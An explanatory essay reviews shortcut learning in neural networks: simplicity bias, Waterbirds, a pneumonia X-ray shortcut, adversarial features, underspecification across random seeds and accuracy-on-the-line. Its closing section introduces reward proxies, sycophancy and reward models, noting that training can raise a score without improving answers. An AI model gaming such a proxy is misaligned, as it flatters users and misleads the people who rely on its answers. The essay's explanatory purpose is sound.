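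Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures. They placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image classifiers learned to use only the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs did not change their outputs, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

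Shah and colleagues proved that this must happen for a network with one hidden layer, on simplified data where one number separates the classes by a threshold and another separates them into three bands. The way gradient descent works suggests why. In the three-band number, one class lies in the middle and the other lies on both sides. Giving that number a little weight moves half of the outer class in the right direction and half in the wrong one, so at the start of training the gradient doesn't consistently increase the weight. Putting weight on the threshold number lowers the loss from the first step. Once that number separates all the examples by a comfortable margin, the loss is close to zero and the gradient is too small for the network to learn much else.

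This preference can even lower accuracy on the i.i.d. test. In another experiment, the simple number predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the complex ones predicted it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on the test set, and shuffling the simple number lowered that to 50%. Without the simple number in the data, they reached 100%. The researchers had searched over the learning rate, the batch size and two other training settings, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. In the cow example, training finds the shortcut because no other rule scores higher, but here gradient descent failed to find a better rule that was available. A developer who saw the 95% score would have had no reason to suspect that 100% was possible.

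Wilson argues that large networks generalise because they are biased towards simple solutions. Shah and colleagues suggest, based on experiments, that the same bias produces shortcuts when the simplest rule that fits the data is not the intended one. They conjecture that spurious features are often simple, which would make such shortcuts common.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary photographs, because real pictures rarely contain one simple feature that determines the label. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the evidence for an extreme bias came from partly artificial data, because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature. They define features rigorously and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than the networks people use.

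### How much accuracy do shortcuts cost?

How much a shortcut hurts accuracy depends on which examples one looks at. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured this with a data set called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto photographs of water or land, putting most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. This gives four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

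Sagawa and colleagues also used two existing data sets with a known spurious correlation. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, very few of the men have blond hair. In MultiNLI, the network must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" appear far more often in contradictory pairs. The table gives the results of ordinary training, including worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

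| Data set | Misleading cue | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Small groups have little effect on average accuracy. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so a network that got 40% of them wrong would lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy on similar data.

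These networks had classified nearly all of their training examples correctly, including those in the smallest groups, but they had memorised many of the exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early on Waterbirds, a standard precaution against overfitting, the failure became much worse. Average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7% on the test set and about the same on the training set. Guessing would have got half of that group right, so the low score suggests that the network was following the background almost every time and handled the exceptions only later, partly by memorising them.

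Baseline accuracy on Waterbirds varies between studies. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 98.1% average and 70.7% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, ten points above Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group figure. Claims of improvement over ordinary training should therefore use a baseline from the same study. The 2023 study also reports that the average for the same networks falls from 98.1% to 88.1% when all four groups count equally.

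### A shortcut in hospital X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a shortcut that nobody had planned, unlike the one Sagawa and colleagues deliberately put in Waterbirds. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and also tested them on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both institutions scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two and 0.815 on the X-rays from Indiana.

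Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). About 91% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, had an AUC of 0.861. A network can also easily identify where an X-ray comes from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both institutions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* gives one possible clue, a metal token that hospital staff place in the picture.

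The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.931 on Mount Sinai and NIH patients together but 0.815 in Indiana, and most of the difference seems to arise because the higher score included credit for telling the two hospitals apart. On each hospital's patients alone, where knowing the hospital is no help, the same network had an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The Indiana score is no lower than either, so the network doesn't seem to have become worse at detecting pneumonia there. The Indiana score is imprecise, though, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

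To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew several training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. Every group had the same overall pneumonia rate, but the two institutions' shares of the cases varied. When the institutions had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the internal score rose but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is better evidence than the original comparison because hospitals differ in many ways, and the researchers changed only the rates.

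A random split of the pooled X-rays would not have revealed the problem, since both halves contain the same hospitals with the same rates. Testing within one hospital is better but not completely safe. Zech and colleagues found that a network could also identify the department an X-ray came from, and departments differ in how sick their patients are.

### Shortcuts that people cannot see

People can see grass and metal tokens once they know to look, but the changes that produce an adversarial example are often too slight to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network gets it wrong, such as the sloth classified as a race car. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated these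 failures as flukes caused by a shortage of data or by the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, and with f scaled to average zero, the feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. The feature is robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to each image:

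E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition.

Such features can be very accurate. Suppose an image consists of 3,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and each is on average 0.01 higher than normal in cat pictures and 0.01 lower in dog pictures. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 hides this difference in any single pixel. But if the pixels vary independently, their total differs from normal by 30 on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the sign of the difference identifies the animal 99.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.02 in the wrong direction changes the total by 60 and makes the sign wrong 99.7% of the time, although a person would still see the same animal.

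Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain features like this by relabelling the CIFAR-10 training set. They chose a wrong class for each picture by a fixed rule, such as cat for every dog, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned it that class. They then used that class as the picture's label, so every picture in the new set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on the original test images with the correct labels.

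The new network got 43.7% of them right, where guessing gives 10%. If it had learned from the features people see, it would have called dogs cats and scored close to zero. The small alterations must therefore have carried information that a network can use to recognize real cats. When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random instead of by a fixed rule, the score was 63.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the network scored 64.4% with the fixed rule and 87.9% with random classes. Networks trained on the normal data scored over 95% on both datasets, so the invisible features support much of the usual accuracy.

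Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They built new images that produced nearly the same internal activity as the originals in a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. A network trained in the ordinary way on these new images resisted attacks fairly well. The vulnerability therefore depends on what the data contain as well as on how the network learns. Networks that learn from similar data tend to learn the same features, which helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

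On this account, a non-robust feature is a shortcut because it passes the i.i.d. test but fails when conditions change. Here, though, an attacker has to change them.

### Objections to the feature account

Visible features could have leaked into the relabelled pictures. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a simple classifier that could use only robust features. Trained on the version with randomly chosen labels, the classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from faint traces of ordinary features. Trained on the version with the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concludes that the fixed-rule result, which matters more for the argument, still holds.

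Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He searched for alterations that fooled one network but left ten others unaffected. These fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as standard attacks. But they fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard attacks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these alterations, the new network scored only 2.5% on the correct labels because it had learned to associate the visible content of the images with the wrong labels.

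Nakkiran also built a case in which overfitting causes the vulnerability. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, which a simple rule can do even under very large disturbances. He gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of them. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, before it fitted the wrong labels.

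Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the bugs would still leave the features. Both sides' experiments fit this position. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on the distinction and calls examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the account more broadly by examining non-robust features in other kinds of training, such as learning from unlabeled images.

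Ilyas and colleagues assume that a classifier uses any feature that helps. This is in some tension with the simplicity experiments, in which Shah and colleagues' networks ignored dozens of perfectly predictive features once they had a simple one. Shah and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to this neglect, because an attacker then needs to alter only one feature. Both explanations may be right, but for different data. When one simple feature predicts every label, a network can fit the training data without learning any others. Natural photographs offer no such feature, so a network has to combine many weak ones.

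More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, as the toy network did when it stored five features in two numbers. When five directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so raising one feature by 1 also raises the reading of each neighbour by 0.31. In a large network, an attacker could make tiny changes to many features that add up to a large false reading of another.

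In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the earlier account by proposing that adversarial training makes the network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. If so, the ResNet18 result is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, because dropping those features would reduce superposition whether or not superposition contributed to the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis say that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism.

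### Do language models learn shortcuts too?

A language model can fail in the same way on a new data set. For *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained XLM-RoBERTa-base, a small multilingual model, to detect fake news in Urdu. In the first data set, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. The model was right about 93% of the time on held-out articles from that set. On a second data set, where both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words, it labeled 99.7% of the articles fake and was right 50.1% of the time. A model trained on the second set and tested on the first was right 77.3% of the time.

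Haroon concludes that the first model had learned to treat long articles as fake. The results fit this conclusion but don't establish it. Cutting every article in the first set to 50 words barely changed the score on that set, so the model did not need the full difference in length to do well there. Haroon did not report how the model trained on shortened articles did on the second data set, which would have been more informative. Some of the figures also need care. Haroon reports an F1 score, a measure that combines two kinds of error, of 0.005 for the failed transfer, but a model that gives nearly the same answer to every article in a balanced set should score about 0.33.

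Haroon's English results suggest a different shortcut: recognizing an article's source. In one data set, all the real articles came from the news agency Reuters and the fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The model scored 100% on held-out articles from that set and 50.1% on another collection. Even a simple method based on word counts scored 100%, so the two sources were easy to tell apart without judging whether anything was true.

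*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a shortcut in reasoning. Many language models solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, a method called chain of thought. To work out "double 2, square the result, add 1", a model writes each calculation into one growing text and can look back at all of it. Yang and colleagues compared this with a recursive model, which solves each subproblem in a separate text and passes back only the answer. Both models were transformers, the network design behind most current language models, and were trained on the same worked solutions.

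The chain-of-thought model needed more examples than the recursive model but eventually did as well on new problems like those in training. Its accuracy collapsed when solutions were only moderately longer than those in training, while the recursive model remained accurate on much longer ones. The chain-of-thought model is given the full text, which contains cues that the recursive model is never given. In one case, the answer to an inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, so a model can learn to copy it instead of doing the remaining work.

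Yang and colleagues explain this with the same kind of guarantee that Wilson relies on. It favours rules that take few bits to write down, but it covers only data like the training data. "Copy the earlier number" may be shorter than the rule for solving the problem, and if both fit the training data, a learner biased toward short rules will learn the copying rule. They prove that a chain-of-thought model can be perfect on complete solutions from the training distribution and still fail when given one of the subproblems alone.

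The argument gives a reason to doubt that size alone will remove shortcuts. A larger model can represent the intended rule, but so could the chain-of-thought model, and it still learned the shortcut. The argument does not show how often the strongest current models make such mistakes, since they learn from far more varied text, in which fewer accidental patterns hold throughout. Results from XLM-RoBERTa-base cannot establish this either, because the model is much too small. The SpuriVerse questions provide better evidence because they misled much larger models, though those models are also no longer current.

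## Why do models with equal test scores differ on new data?

In the cow example, the background was the more accurate cue, so every network with the best possible score had to rely on it, and retraining would produce the same fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure. One of its examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they believe to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so the most accurate network on those photographs would have to use the ink. The ink would be missing in a clinic where the network examines the lesion before a doctor does.

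Networks trained in the same way on the same data can fail differently. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. If those models behave differently under a distribution shift, no one can tell from the test score how the returned model will behave.

A shortcut can come from either cause. Suppose the animal's shape and the background each indicated the right label in 95% of the cow photographs. A network could then reach 95% accuracy with either cue, and the training procedure would determine which one it used. The procedure may consistently produce networks that use the same cue, as it did when Shah and colleagues' networks always used the simplest number. Otherwise, the cue may depend on chance.

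### Two epidemics that start the same way

The simplest example that D'Amour and colleagues give has only two parameters. Epidemiologists often divide a population of N people into susceptible, infected and recovered. If S people are susceptible and I are infected, the number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

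dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early counts of infected people determine only that rate. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5). If ten people in a city of a million are infected at the start, both versions predict between 540 and 550 infected people on day 20.

The forecasts separate when susceptible people become scarce. Let R = βD, the number of people whom one case infects at the start. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R, because each case then infects only one other person. At that moment the infected share of the population is

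1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

The disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 has R = 3, and at its peak about 30% of the population is infected, or 300,000 people in the city of a million. The one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 has R = 1.4 and peaks at about 4.5%, or 45,000 people.

D'Amour and colleagues used gradient descent to fit the transmission rate β and the duration of infection D to data from the early days of a simulated epidemic. The loss is almost the same for every pair of values that gives the right growth rate, so gradient descent stops at the first such pair it reaches, which depends on the starting value of D. Some fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The simulated data came from the same equations that were being fitted, so the equations did not cause the disagreement. In practice, epidemiologists also use outside information, such as studies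 of how the virus develops in patients to estimate D and surveys of contacts between people to estimate β.

### Fifty networks that differ only in the random seed

A neural network has far more parameters that the data can leave undetermined. Training also involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the program's random-number generator, determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

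D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same code and data but different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images, varying the seed and the method of initializing the new weights. They tested all the networks on damaged copies of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

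| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. If their scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would differ by about 11 points. A developer could not have picked the best one from its ImageNet score, because that score showed no clear correlation with accuracy on any of the damaged sets.

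The variation on ObjectNet was much smaller, but still larger than chance would produce if the networks were interchangeable. The variation on ImageNet was no larger than chance would produce. On average, two ResNet-50 networks gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. Some of that increase is unsurprising, since networks that are wrong more often have more ways to disagree.

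The seed explains only a small part of the failure. All 50 networks did badly on pixelated images, with an average loss of 56 points, and the seed changed that loss by only a few points, so trying more seeds would not have fixed the problem.

However, changing the seed may miss models that differ more, and D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, looked for such models directly. They trained several networks together and penalized any two that responded to the same small changes in the input. They measured each network's response by the gradient of its output with respect to the input, which shows how much each part of the image affects the answer. The penalty was the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. A second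 penalty kept the networks from reducing the first by using patterns that never occur in natural images.

On a set of questions about photographs, this training method produced three networks that gave the same answers to most of the training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture. Some networks trained this way did better under distribution shift than ordinarily trained ones. Teney and colleagues argue that a developer cannot use accuracy on familiar data to choose among them without further assumptions. To choose, the developer needs labelled examples from the new conditions or knowledge of the task.

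### Genetic scores and an unfamiliar camera

Underspecification also affects linear models, including those that estimate a medical trait from a person's genes. Many genetic variants sit close together and are usually inherited together, so researchers group them into clusters and use one from each. In the population that supplied the data, the choice hardly matters. In another population, variants from the same cluster may occur together less often, so a variant that only accompanied the one with the biological effect predicts the trait less well.

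D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 such models that predict pressure inside the eye, each using different variants from the same clusters. All 1,000 did about equally well on new British participants, but their errors varied far more among participants the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' scores in the two groups was only 0.135. Choosing variants by a standard rule gave slightly better results than choosing at random in the British group, but no advantage in the non-British group. The correlation is low partly because the British scores were so close together, but a developer would have had only those scores for choosing among the models.

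Medical imaging models with equal test scores can differ on new data in their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they give match the actual frequency of disease. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random seed. The networks' AUC varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, so some extra variation was expected, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain all of it (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed probability could therefore refer different numbers of people depending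 on which of the two networks it used.

### Language models trained more than once

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained five copies from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had test accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then used sentences where the pronoun might refer to someone in a given profession, and measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the answer. The correlation between this effect and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Test accuracy barely predicted how strongly a model relied on gender stereotypes.

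Language models also get similar scores while giving different answers. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual questions was only moderate. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, this means that two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

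Disagreement between models this small is not strong evidence that they learned different rules, because they often guess, and two models that guess will disagree even if they have learned the same things. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences in measured gender bias, but they attribute these to unreliable bias tests rather than to real differences between models. This is a reason for some caution about the BERT result too. Two of the largest models had unusual accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training that ordinary monitoring would have caught.

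Fine-tuning an existing language model also involves chance. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On one set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85% and varied by only 0.24 points between seeds, but two models gave different answers to about one question in 20. The figures in their most dramatic example are inconsistent. They report average accuracy of 90% on a paraphrase task, but with two models both right on only 52% of the items. If each of two models is right on 90% of the items, both must be right on at least 80%.

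Recent and much larger models are still sensitive to the seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They repeated one training run with three seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This spread was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the method. The two runs with almost equal scores are closer to underspecification, since one model failed to give its answer in the requested form 10% of the time and the other only 3%. The run that scored 68.7% is strictly not a case of underspecification, because its test score reveals the problem.

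All three models reasoned in Greek when asked in Greek, so the training produced that habit consistently, while other habits varied by chance. Three runs are too few to estimate how often a bad run occurs. These results also don't show how much the random seed matters when a company trains a leading model from scratch, because repeating such a run ten times to find out would cost far too much.

### When test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

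*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the main evidence against a pessimistic reading. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy under a distribution shift. For many shifts, when they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models lay almost exactly on a line, so a model's ordinary accuracy was enough to predict its accuracy on the new data.

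The researchers first transformed each accuracy with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which stretches out the differences near 100%. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for. R² was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test, above 0.99 for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. For the photographs, they scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst.

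The models included older methods as well as neural networks. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not above it. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet sometimes moved it above the line. On camera-trap images, these pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, perhaps because they had learned from ImageNet to recognise objects from many viewpoints. The fit was also looser on these images, with an R² of 0.88 for pretrained models and 0.54 for the rest.

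A simple model explains how a line can arise. Suppose a classifier adds up the input numbers with certain weights and answers according to the sign of the total. If the noise follows a bell curve, its accuracy is Φ(z), where z is the strength of the signal in the total divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Now suppose that the shift multiplies the signal by α and the noise by γ for every classifier. Then

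Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

which is a line. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier that was right 84% of the time falls to about 76%, and one that was right 97.7% of the time falls to about 92%. Miller and colleagues also allow the shift to push all the inputs in one random direction. When the input consists of thousands of numbers, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given classifier's weights, so the push hardly affects it.

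### How both findings can hold

Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy ranged from poor to excellent, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same accuracy. A correlation that is very strong over the whole range can be too weak to notice within a narrow part of it. Suppose the accuracy of many models on shifted data has a standard deviation of 15 points, and a line predicts it from their ordinary test accuracy with an R² of 0.995. The scores would still scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about one point, so we could not use the line to rank two models whose ordinary test scores differ by a tenth of a point.

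D'Amour and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. BiT scored ten points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet and also scored higher on every altered set in the table, so the ImageNet scores correctly indicated which model would do better on those sets. Among the 50 ResNet-50 networks, however, ImageNet scores indicated very little about how each network would do on the altered sets.

The line also describes only average accuracy. Two models at the same point on it can make different mistakes, treat a group of patients differently or rely on a stereotype to different degrees. A developer who expects a mild shift has good reason to prefer a model with a clearly higher test score, but needs some other test to choose among models that are nearly tied.

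The kind of shift also matters, because the argument for a line holds only if the shift weakens every classifier's signal in the same proportion. Suppose one classifier relies on a coarse pattern with a signal of 10 and noise of 10, and another relies on a fine pattern with a signal of 1 and noise of 1. Both have z = 1 and are right 84% of the time, so they score the same on the standard test. A poor camera then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each pattern. The coarse pattern's noise rises from 10 to √109, or about 10.4, and accuracy falls only to 83%. The fine pattern's noise rises from 1 to √10, or about 3.2, and accuracy falls to 62%.

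Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10. When they added the same amount of noise in every direction, the line relating models' accuracy on the original images to their accuracy on the noisy ones had an R² of 0.44. When they matched the noise to the images' own pattern of variation, adding more in directions where the images vary more, R² rose to 0.93.

### Where the relation breaks or reverses

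Among the practical applications that Miller and colleagues studied, the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was weakest for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph the tissue. Among models that were right 95% of the time on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced but did not eliminate it.

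A model with higher test accuracy can even be less accurate on other data. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of natural, correctly labelled photographs on which a standard model's accuracy falls by about 20 points as its CIFAR-10 accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The researchers selected these photographs for this property from CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10. On CINIC-10 as a whole, Miller and colleagues found that accuracy rises almost linearly with CIFAR-10 accuracy. A strong overall trend can therefore hide a group of images on which models get worse as their test accuracy improves. Because the photographs were selected to show this effect, the result doesn't show how common such groups are.

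Incorrect labels in the training data are one possible cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that label noise can reverse the relation between test accuracy and accuracy on new data when the inputs also contain many nuisance features, which do not help predict the label. They also proved that, for linear classifiers, these conditions can produce a large error on shifted data. The finding resembles Nakkiran's experiment, in which fitting wrong labels made a robust network easy to attack.

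Spurious correlations can bend the line instead. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared accuracy on different groups within the data and found a moon-shaped curve when such a correlation was present. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) had shown that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which two networks agree also follows a line with a similar slope. One can therefore estimate accuracy on unlabelled images from new conditions by measuring how often several networks agree. Under a spurious correlation, however, *Accuracy on the Curve* found that the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve. The estimate will then be too optimistic, because networks that follow the same shortcut agree when they are wrong.

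### Same output, different internals

Two networks can also give the same answer to every input and still work differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that such differences matter. For example, two programs can draw the same symmetrical face in different ways. One draws the left half and mirrors it, while the other has separate instructions for each half. The difference appears only when someone tries to change the picture. Changing one number widens both eyes in the mirroring program but only one eye in the other.

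Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured when a network implements the same concept several times separately, and entangled when parts that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which implements each concept once and keeps independent parts from affecting one another.

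Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from very small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so one picture shows the network's output for every position. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred new networks from the networks that drew them. Over many generations, visitors arrived at a picture of a skull. The researchers then gave the same arrangement of units new random weights and trained it by gradient descent until it drew the same skull.

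In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appeared in the early layers and persisted. The trained network did not represent the two sides as symmetrical until its final layer. Varying some single weights in the bred network changed the height of the mouth, and varying another closed an eye. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the skull. Orderly features might have been present in combinations of units rather than in single ones, so the researchers also examined combinations and changed many weights together in random directions. The difference between the networks remained.

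The cause of this difference is less clear. The bred network grew from a simpler one, people selected its ancestors, and those ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a similar breeding program given a fixed target picture produced more bloated networks, which suggests that the fixed objective matters more than gradient descent. Training on a single skull also does little to make a network learn that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues say that training on many skulls might lead to a unified representation, but they leave that experiment to others.

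For large models, the evidence is only suggestive. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. Kumar and colleagues think this suggests that it used separate procedures for different objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which they say could mean either that its procedures had merged or that it had separate procedures that all worked. The answers alone don't show which is true, and a few prompts can't rule out simpler explanations, such as how often similar questions appeared in the training text.

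Follow-up work has started to test what causes fractured representations and what harm they do. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions in small networks, but only for a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection. If so, gradient descent does not inevitably produce fractured representations. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares networks with identical outputs and argues that the unified ones forget less when they learn something new. Its unified networks also come from Picbreeder. No large language model has a bred counterpart with identical outputs, so researchers cannot repeat the comparison directly at that scale.

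## What happens when training rewards a stand-in for the real goal?

The cow photographs left out cows on beaches, but every label was correct. Developers who want a language model to give helpful answers have no such labels, because a request to explain a contract, for example, has too many good answers to list in advance. They instead train the model to increase a score they can compute for any answer. The score is only a proxy for helpfulness, so training can raise it without improving the answers.

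### Where the reward comes from

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. A model first learns from a large body of text, then from examples of good responses. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives the model prompts, scores its responses, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward.

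People are too slow to score every response, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns to give each response a number r, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

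A response that scores 1 higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 higher should win 88%.

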